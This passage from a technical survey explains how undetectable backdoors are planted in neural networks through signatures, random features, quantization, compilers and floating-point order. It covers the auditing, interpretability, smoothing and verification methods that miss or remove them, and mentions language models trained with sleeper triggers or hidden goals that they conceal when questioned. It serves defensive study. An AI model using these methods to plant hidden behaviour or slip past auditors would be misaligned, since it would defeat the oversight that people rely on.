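A 512-bit signature and one bit for the answer would fit into the lowest bits of 513 pixels, changing each by at most one grey level. Every input on which the two classifiers differ contains a valid signature, so finding one would require forging a signature, which an auditor cannot do even with the weights. Seeing other people's triggered inputs does not help, because each signature is valid for only one message.

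An auditor with the weights might still recognise the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can check certain signatures, so the check could run alongside the normal layers of a deeper network. They do not prove that it would escape notice. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification and identifies the overhead of processing the signature as its main drawback.

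Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor. The signature check always fails on ordinary inputs, and slightly changing its weights doesn't alter that, so their gradients are zero and backpropagation doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can extend this to any yes-or-no network by replacing it with three copies of itself and a final majority vote. Slightly changing any one weight can affect at most one copy's vote, which never changes the majority, so every gradient is zero and training leaves the whole network unchanged.

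### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

Their white-box backdoor applies to a simpler kind of classifier, which uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sgn(w · cos(2π(Gx + b)))

G is a matrix of random numbers drawn from the normal distribution, and b is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each row g of G produces one feature, the cosine of 2π(g·x + b). The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight in w, adds the results and returns the sign of the total, +1 or −1. Training changes only w.

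A cosine repeats whenever its phase, g·x + b, rises by 1, and it changes sign whenever the phase rises by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws the rows of G so that g·k is very close to one of these half-integers for every row. Adding k to an input then gives

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π g·k) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

All the features change sign at once, so the total does too, whatever weights training has chosen. Take k = (2, 1), an input x = (0.2, 0.4), and two features that both have a weight of 1:

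| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row g | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Value in b | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| g·k | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase for x | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cosine for x | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Phase for x + k | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Cosine for x + k | −0.81 | 0.31 |

The total changes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the answer from +1 to −1. In this example k is large compared with x, but in the full construction k alters only a few of many inputs. The proof also requires that the original total is not too close to zero, because g·k is only approximately a half-integer.

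The rows of G look like ordinary random numbers except along the direction of k, where they fall into narrow, evenly spaced bands. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If k has 10 nonzero entries, its length is 2√10, or about 6.3, and the bands are about 1/6.3, or 0.16, apart. The rows spread over several units along k, so the bands blur together when viewed along a slightly different direction.

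Finding out whether such bands exist, without knowing the direction, is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem (CLWE). Other researchers had shown that CLWE is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues connect it to backdoors as follows:

1. Someone receives a set of rows and has to say whether they are ordinary or banded.
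2. They use the rows as G and train w in the normal way, which produces an honest model or a backdoored one.
3. They give the finished model to a program that supposedly detects backdoors.
4. The program's verdict tells them which kind of rows they received.

An efficient detector would therefore solve CLWE. The argument applies to any detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so the model could contain the backdoor even if the company proved to a client that it ran the right program on the right data. But this construction is less useful to an attacker than its secrecy suggests, because anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that a person without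 the key can efficiently find changes that work even better.

### A working version in Python

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported building this backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their main test used 64 inputs, 10 of them altered by the key, with 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key changed 86.9% of the backdoored classifier's answers.

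According to the proof, the rate should have been near 100%. The researchers traced the shortfall to their program, which had allowed g·k to differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1. Small errors in 1,200 features can add up to more than the classifier's margin. With a tolerance of 0.001, the key changed at least 99.8% of answers.

Replacing the key with a random vector changed 48.9% of answers, about as many as a coin toss would. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor responds specifically to its key. The result also illustrates the weakness that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, because someone who can query this classifier could probably change a given answer by trying a few random vectors.

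Six statistical tests found no significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. Three examined the numbers in G, and three compared the models' scores, labels and confidence. Repeating two of the tests in ten settings, with keys that altered between 8% and 50% of the inputs, gave the same result. Pairs of clean models also passed, which shows that the tests do not raise false alarms, but not that they would catch a detectable backdoor. Running them on a deliberately crude backdoor would have been a better check.

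The experiment shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic software, but a determined auditor might still find the backdoor in these particular models. The hardness proofs apply as the problem grows, and the largest model had only 128 inputs and a 40-number key. Collins and colleagues did not reproduce the proofs. They also did not test further training, defences that add noise to the input, or an auditor who chooses each query after seeing the last answer. Records of past inputs could also expose the attacker, since each use of the backdoor adds the same k.

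### Deeper networks

Random Fourier features have a single hidden layer, and few current image classifiers use them. Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to ordinary pretrained image networks. Their attack adds a weak signal to some of the weights in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The signal lies along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, and the attack covers it with random noise. Detecting it would mean solving sparse PCA, the statistical problem of determining whether random vectors vary slightly more along one unknown direction with few coordinates.

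On a standard set of small colour photographs, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time in three types of network. Three existing detectors did little better than chance. The networks lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a user might notice if they had a clean version to compare.

The proof compares the backdoored network with the original network plus random noise, not with one fresh from training. It therefore doesn't rule out a site detecting and refusing every model that seems to contain added noise, but the site would also refuse harmless models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) pursues the same goal by placing the backdoor in the intermediate values of modern classifiers.

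Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer chooses the random matrix together with a secret vector, so that adding the vector to an input hardly changes the result. In one demonstration, a network gave nearly the same output for a picture of an ankle boot and a heavily altered version of it.

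Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish these weights from honestly trained ones. When the weights compress n numbers into m, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), while the trainer's advantage in finding matching inputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Ignoring smaller factors, compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives the auditor an advantage of at most about 0.1 and the trainer one of about 2¹⁰⁰.

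Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such matching pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The difference is what the trainer knows, so reading the weights more carefully would not help. A trainer could also legitimately reveal z to prove who made the model.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes how a maker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any network that it obfuscates before release. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that nobody can work out how it operates, and companies may do this honestly to protect trade secrets. The backdoor method requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too inefficient for practical use.

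| Backdoor | Networks covered | What the auditor may use | Unproved assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Answers only | Secure signatures exist | The signature check may be visible in the weights |
| Random features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | All weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | One before-and-after pair reveals the key |
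| Sparse signal, Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard | Some loss of accuracy |
| Matching inputs, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All weights and unlimited computing | None for secrecy; lattice problems for the trainer's advantage | It can only make different inputs look alike |
| Obfuscation, Kalavasis and colleagues | Any obfuscated network | All weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Too slow to use |

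Each of these attacks requires a trainer to plant the backdoor on purpose. They are not evidence that ordinary training would produce one by accident, and they don't stop detectors from finding cruder backdoors like those in *BadNets*.

### How secure the assumptions are

Two of the backdoors rely on lattice problems, which AI systems studied intensively in 2026. In August, OpenAI published a proof about the closest vector problem, which is finding the lattice point nearest to a given point. The proof showed that even some approximate versions are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Within days, other people also used AI to extend the result to much looser approximations.

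The cryptographer Chris Peikert, interviewed in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), thought the result should raise confidence a little. The evidence is indirect because cryptography relies on versions of lattice problems that allow even looser approximations. The same episode discussed a claimed fast quantum attack on a related problem, which worried researchers for about a week until a rebuttal appeared.

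On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind two American encryption standards. It is faster than earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 cryptographers found that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper, told NPR that the algorithm would matter only if quantum computers were at least as large as the Earth (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more worried because AI is producing discoveries in mathematics so quickly.

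In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said the new algorithm had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, but three other papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The backdoor in random Fourier features relies on arbitrary lattices, which have no special structure, so on balance these results slightly strengthen the case that the backdoor is undetectable.

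In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. If the weaknesses affect the signature scheme used in an existing backdoor, someone who knows how to exploit them might be able to forge a signature and expose the backdoor. An attacker building a new backdoor can choose a different scheme, because almost any signature scheme would work.

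The supposed difficulty of sparse PCA rests on a separate assumption, also unproven, that the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

### What interpretability methods recover

Interpretability researchers try to work out what calculation a network's weights perform. Most of their recent work is on language models and uses three main tools.

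A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. It tests whether they contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true. A feature dictionary breaks each list of activations, a, into a few simpler parts:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary's entries, or features, and training keeps almost all the strengths f₁ to fₙ at zero for any one input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Circuit analysis traces how some features cause others, and finally the output.

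The best evidence that hidden behaviour can be found comes from models in which researchers planted it. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers tested probes on language models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probes distinguished triggered from ordinary activations almost perfectly, although the researchers had built them from generic questions, not examples of the trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using feature dictionaries, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed.

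Sceptics can point to how much interpretability tools leave unexplained. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes dictionaries with up to 34 million entries for one language model. They accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations studied, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues said their circuit analysis gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Google DeepMind researchers also reported in 2025 that probes based on dictionary features did worse than plain probes at recognising harmful requests.

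*AuditBench* (2026), a larger set of audits, also gave mixed results. It contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, which the models do not disclose when questioned. An AI agent that audited them did best with tools that prompted the model with many varied questions. Tools that examined the model's internal workings helped less, and the agent often failed to use evidence that a tool had uncovered.

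In all these audits, the auditor has the advantage of knowing that someone planted a behaviour. A clean result on a model of unknown origin is harder to interpret. A dictionary learned from ordinary inputs may have no entry for a trigger that never appears in them. For the networks covered by the white-box proofs, no efficient interpretability method can find the backdoor by examining the model in advance.

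Those proofs do not cover an observer who monitors the model while the attacker uses the backdoor. The triggered input then passes through the network, and a probe might detect unusual activations. Continuous monitoring could therefore be more useful than a single inspection before deployment, although the attacker needs to succeed only once if the first wrong answer unlocks a door.

### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

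Another approach is to estimate the probability of a behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests. Wu and Hilton compared two ways of doing this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024).

Importance sampling tests inputs that are likely to cause the behaviour more often than they normally occur, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability in the altered tests, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a certain phrase normally appears once in a billion inputs and always causes a failure. If a tester puts the phrase in half the tests, half of them fail, and each failure counts as 10⁻⁹/0.5. The average over all the tests is 10⁻⁹, the correct rate, after a few tests instead of billions.

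The other method, activation extrapolation, fits a simple probability distribution to the network's intermediate values or scores and uses it to calculate how often an extreme result should occur. Both methods did better than ordinary random testing, and importance sampling did best.

Importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the behaviour, and no efficient search can find them for a backdoor triggered by a valid signature. Extrapolation works only if rare results are extreme versions of common ones, but a valid signature changes the classifier's answer abruptly. Even a perfect estimate would only confirm that the trigger almost never occurs by chance. These methods are better suited to accidental failures in honestly trained models than to backdoors.

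### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls this blind removal, because the method treats clean and backdoored models alike. Most of the defences in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) that work on the model itself fine-tune or retrain it on harmless examples. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, weakened the backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues in some networks but not reliably. A signature backdoor can survive any amount of fine-tuning.

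Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, which leaves the weights alone. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and averages the scores. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, the averages for two inputs x and x′ can differ by at most

(e√2 / σ) × the distance between x and x′

where e√2 is about 3.84 and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input number. If σ is ten times the size of the backdoor's change, that change can move the average by at most 0.38. An average of 0.5 would therefore keep its sign. The guarantee holds for any classifier, however malicious its maker.

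Smoothing takes many forward passes. A calculation like the researchers' shows that 1,000 noisy copies give an estimate within 0.1 of the true average about 98.7% of the time. The noise also makes the answers less accurate, especially where the correct answer changes quickly between similar inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level, σ, can plant a backdoor triggered by a larger change to the input, and adding enough noise to stop that backdoor could make the classifier useless.

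*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) uses an idea from cryptography to avoid giving the model the real input. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the arithmetic wraps around, as it does for bits, each query on its own is completely random, so a trigger in x never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the final answer is wrong at most 2% of the time.

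Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a technique of this kind can remove every backdoor if the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one in which a few simple repeating patterns carry much of the information. The technique needs only the model's answers, not its weights. There is no obvious reason to expect the correct labels for photographs to have this property, so this stronger guarantee applies to fewer tasks.

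A client can also try to prevent the backdoor during training. For the attack on random Fourier features, the client could supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the company, then require cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed program. Producing that proof takes the company considerably more work than the training itself. The method suits a client who is buying only computing power, because one who also relies on the company to design the training has no agreed program to check the training against.

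## Is the function that was verified the function that runs?

Smoothing gives a guarantee about an average over many noisy runs. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the network itself gives the same label to every input in some region. The region is usually a small box around one input. For a picture x* and a limit ε, the box contains every picture in which each pixel differs from the matching pixel of x* by at most ε. Even if each pixel of a 28 × 28 picture can change by only one grey level in either direction, the box holds 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴) pictures, far too many to test.

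A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the search was inconclusive. A sound verifier never reports that a false property holds, and a complete one proves every true property.

### Bounds for one ReLU layer

Take a classifier with two inputs and one hidden layer:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

m = h₂ − h₁ − 0.3

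Here m is the score for label A minus the score for label B, so the answer is A whenever m is positive. Interval bound propagation replaces every number with a range and works out the range of each result from the ranges before it:

| Quantity | Value for the input (1, 0.5) | Range if each input may change by 0.1 | Range if each input may change by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
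| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| h₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| m | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 | −0.5 to 1.8 |

With changes of up to 0.1, m is always at least 0.3, so every input in the box gets the label A. With changes of up to 0.3, the range for m includes negative numbers, so the method is inconclusive. The lower limit of −0.5 is lower than m can actually go, because it combines the smallest h₂, which needs x₁ to be 0.7, with the largest h₁, which needs x₁ to be 1.3.

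A verifier can do better by keeping formulas instead of ranges and treating the two sides of the ReLU as separate cases:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 = 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.6.

The label is therefore A throughout the larger box too. Most leading verifiers combine such bounds with a search through cases, a method called branch and bound.

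### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases, so 100 of them could produce 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Good bounds let a verifier discard most cases, but probably no method can always avoid this exponential growth, because deciding whether some input to a ReLU network breaks the property is NP-complete. That means the problem is NP-hard, though a proposed counterexample is easy to check.

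The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) returns 1 for the one combination that makes this clause false, and 0 for all others. The network has one such neuron for each clause, so the output y₁ = 1 − (the sum of these neurons) reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

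Fractions such as 0.5 could still bring y₁ up to 1 without solving the puzzle. To rule them out, a second output, y₂, adds up max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) for every variable x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that was fast for every ReLU network could solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm can do that.

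Verifiers can still solve many individual puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables.

### What current verifiers can prove

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and its developers had written it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The problems varied widely:

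| Networks | Number of weights | Property | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 each | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Two classifiers for small colour photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 160 of 200 |
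| A classifier for slightly larger photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 178 of 200 |
| Six classifiers trained to be provably robust | Not listed | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 38 of 60 |

Small networks can also be hard to verify. Two vision transformers, which use the same kind of layers as language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights each, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties about them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. That result needs confirmation, because the organisers could penalise a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample, and the problems' designers had removed any problems with known counterexamples. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect, and they marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect too.

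The boxes around pictures are also small. One of the six classifiers trained for robustness labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that it would not change if each colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

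A signature backdoor whose trigger changes each pixel by at most one grey level would fall inside such a box, so a sound verifier could never certify the backdoored network. The verifier would run out of time unless it forged a signature, but verifiers also run out of time on many networks that have no backdoor.

### Sums that depend on their order

These proofs usually concern a function of exact real numbers. A computer rounds after each step, so it evaluates a slightly different function. The 32-bit format, or single precision, has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even numbers, and adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. The 64-bit format, double precision, has 53 digits:

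| Calculation, from left to right | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Double precision has the same problem with larger numbers, since 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0. Every neuron in a dense or convolutional layer computes a long sum, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the library and the batch size.

Unless a network was built maliciously, the function that runs normally differs only slightly from the one that was verified. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three image classifiers before and after compilation, using three compilers on a CPU and a GPU. The outputs always differed, but by less than a millionth, and the labels matched for all 100 test pictures in every setting. If no score is off by more than δ, the label cannot change when the winning score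 leads by more than 2δ. The smallest lead proved in the worked example is 0.1, so an error of a millionth would not change the label there.

When outputs are nearly tied, however, a counterexample can break a property on one machine but not on another, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They scored the contest twice, first with exact outputs and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, they accepted more counterexamples, and the number of incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT.

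Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance on the input limits can turn a true property into a false one, so that a proof and a counterexample for the same problem both count as correct. For 2026 they allowed no tolerance on inputs and recalculated every output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. This makes the scoring repeatable, but a borderline counterexample may still fail on another implementation.

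### Networks built to respond to their environment

A network's maker can turn these small differences into large ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Theoretical soundness means that its bounds are correct for the network in exact arithmetic. Practical soundness means that they are correct for every result the deployed network can return, given its precision, its rounding and all the orders in which it might add numbers.

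A careful verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so its range always contains the exact result. The range also contains the deployed network's result if that network adds in the same order as the verifier. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴, in single precision. The ones sum to 512, the format can represent 2²⁴ + 512 exactly, and the total is 512. A verifier that follows this order computes a range containing only 512. A GPU that adds 2²⁴ first, then the ones, then −2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and returns 0, which is outside that range.

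Szász and colleagues call such a neuron a detector. Later layers can use its output to switch on any behaviour the maker chooses. The researchers added detectors to a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy to make it give wrong answers in certain environments. Two of the modified networks detected the precision of the arithmetic by computing ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2²⁴ or 2⁵³. One failed in single precision and worked in double, and the other did the reverse.

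Three more networks responded to the order of addition. The researchers ran them with two libraries, PyTorch and Flux, and with one or ten pictures at a time:

| Environment | Pictures per batch | Accuracy, Order 1 | Accuracy, Order 2 | Accuracy, Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
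| Flux, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

With PyTorch on a GPU, sending pictures ten at a time instead of one at a time raised the accuracy of Order 1 from 0.11% to 98.11%, although the weights and pictures were the same.

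The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the networks. They ran β-CROWN, an earlier version of the software that won the 2026 competition, in three configurations and the others in one each, for ten configurations in all. All ten found the backdoor in Order 1. Only DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them, RefinePoly and RefineZono, found the one in Order 2, and Szász and colleagues attribute these successes to luck. None found the backdoor in Order 3, which uses the 512 ones, or the backdoor triggered by a precision other than the verifier's own.

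The failure on Order 3 is less worrying in practice than the precision attack, because that network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it, since nobody can reliably list every order that a complex system might use. With the precision attack, a user could verify a network in double precision and deploy it in single precision for speed. The proof would be valid for the double-precision version, but the deployed version would misclassify almost every picture.

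An auditor might notice a weight of 16,777,216. But the maker could divide all the numbers in the sum by 2²⁴ and magnify the result in later layers, so that no single weight would stand out as much.

The experiments in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* used one manufacturer's GPUs and processed one input at a time, so that only the hardware could cause a difference in behavior. The attack flipped a few bits or rearranged weights to generate up to 256 slightly altered copies of a model, and kept searching until one copy behaved differently on the target chip.

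A classifier's output can therefore depend on more than its input and weights, even without a random-number generator. The confinement claim still holds, because the effect stays within the output, but the output can reveal more. If a label changes with the batch size, a user can learn whether other people's requests were running at the same time, a leak that the Batch Isolation Checker would miss. The maker can also pass inspection by supplying a model that behaves well on the tester's computer and badly on the customer's.

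### Backdoors that quantization switches on

Quantization changes a network far more than reordering does. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6, and all three inputs are 1. The weighted sum is 0.2. Rounding each weight to the nearest whole number gives 0, 0 and −1, which changes the sum to −1. Real systems use much finer steps, but they round millions of weights.

Many different sets of weights round to the same quantized network, and an attacker can exploit this. The attacker trains a network to misbehave and works out the range of values that round to each of its quantized weights. The attacker then trains the full-precision network to behave well while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model passes its tests, but a customer who quantizes it gets the malicious version.

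According to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), researchers first demonstrated this on image classifiers. It cites Qu-ANTI-zation, an attack that uses rounding to cause chosen misclassifications. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes a later attack on translation models, which never confused friend and foe in 16-bit tests but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after conversion to 8-bit or 4-bit weights. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an attack on GGUF, a common format for compressed language models, and explains that quantization can itself be the trigger, so the input need not contain a special phrase.

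In most of these attacks, the attacker controls all the weights and designs them for a known quantization method. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports that others tamper with the quantization tool itself. It also cites a study in which 4-bit quantization with no attacker involved largely preserved a model's trustworthiness, though good scores on harmless tasks could hide the remaining problems.

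### Backdoors that appear during compilation

An attacker who controls the compiler can use it to add a backdoor. *ImpNet* (2022) describes one that worked on every triggered input and left accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. The original model doesn't contain the backdoor, so reading its weights or verifying it would not reveal the attack. In a compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, and the researchers considered it generally impractical to find without knowing the exact attack. A malicious compiler could also insert system calls, so this attacker can do far more than change the classifier's labels.

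Chen and colleagues showed that even a compiler that nobody has tampered with can make the network that runs behave differently from the one that was verified. Compilers combine operations to save time. For example, they may replace ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is algebraically equal but can round differently. Suppose that, for an input with the attacker's trigger, a network computes 0.2999999 before compilation and 0.3000001 afterwards. A ReLU that first subtracts 0.3 then outputs zero before compilation and a tiny positive number afterwards, and large weights in later layers can amplify that number enough to change the classification.

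The researchers built six models on this principle and tested them with three unmodified compilers. Before compilation the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation the trigger worked every time, while the labels of ordinary inputs stayed the same.

They also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, all unaltered, and in 31 found an input pattern that changed the label only after compilation. They searched for inputs whose two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny deviation would reverse their order. The finding shows that unaltered models have inputs of this kind, which an attacker could look for, but it is weak evidence that these models contain anything like a planted backdoor.

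### What it costs to close the gap

One approach is to verify the arithmetic that will run. If the precision, the rounding rules and the order of every addition are fixed and known, interval bounds that follow them exactly are practically sound. The verifier then has to reproduce details of the library and the hardware, and the proof no longer applies if any of them changes. If the order of additions can vary, the verifier has to find the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, and they prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the lowest total.

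One can also treat the network as an ordinary program and check it with a general software verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such tools on 912 problems. Among the configurations that gave no wrong answers, the best was one of ESBMC, which solved 162 problems, ran out of time on 539 and ran out of memory on 211. One configuration of another tool, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers but also 121 wrong ones.

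Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem by representing values as whole-number multiples of a small step. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 is then 1 in any order, provided the format can hold the intermediate totals. The rounding error also has a known limit, which makes it possible for verification to be sound in practice. However, engineers must choose the step size and range in advance, and steps that are too coarse reduce accuracy. They must also verify the fixed-point network itself, because a proof about the original network does not carry over.

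An operator who wants to keep floating-point numbers can use deterministic kernels, which always add in the same order. *TAO* (2025) notes that such systems have a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost", since much of a GPU's speed comes from freely dividing up and combining work. It proposes instead checking that each operation's result lies within a tolerance based on rounding theory and measured errors. The operator can then keep the fast kernels but must accept some variation. Setting the batch size to one removes only one source of variation and leaves much of the GPU idle.

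A final option is to test the compiled and quantized model on the hardware that will run it, as *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* recommends. Most evaluations of backdoor defences use full-precision models instead, according to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), although many deployed models are quantized. A service that uses two number formats, three types of GPU and batches of one to eight has 48 combinations to test, and a new driver or compiler version can change the results of all of them.

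## Which protections does each kind of deployment need?

The right protections for a classifier depend mostly on what an attacker controls. In its report AI 100-2, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists six things that an attacker of a predictive system may control: the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, the inputs after deployment, the source code of the learning algorithm, and the ability to send queries. The list suits attacks on a model's answers. An operator who wants to protect the host must also consider other programs on the same GPU and the program that uses the labels:

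| What the attacker controls | Possible effect on the host | Main protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Malformed files can exploit a decoder, and costly inputs can use up time or memory | Fixed input sizes, a sandboxed decoder, time and memory limits | Inputs designed to get a wrong label |
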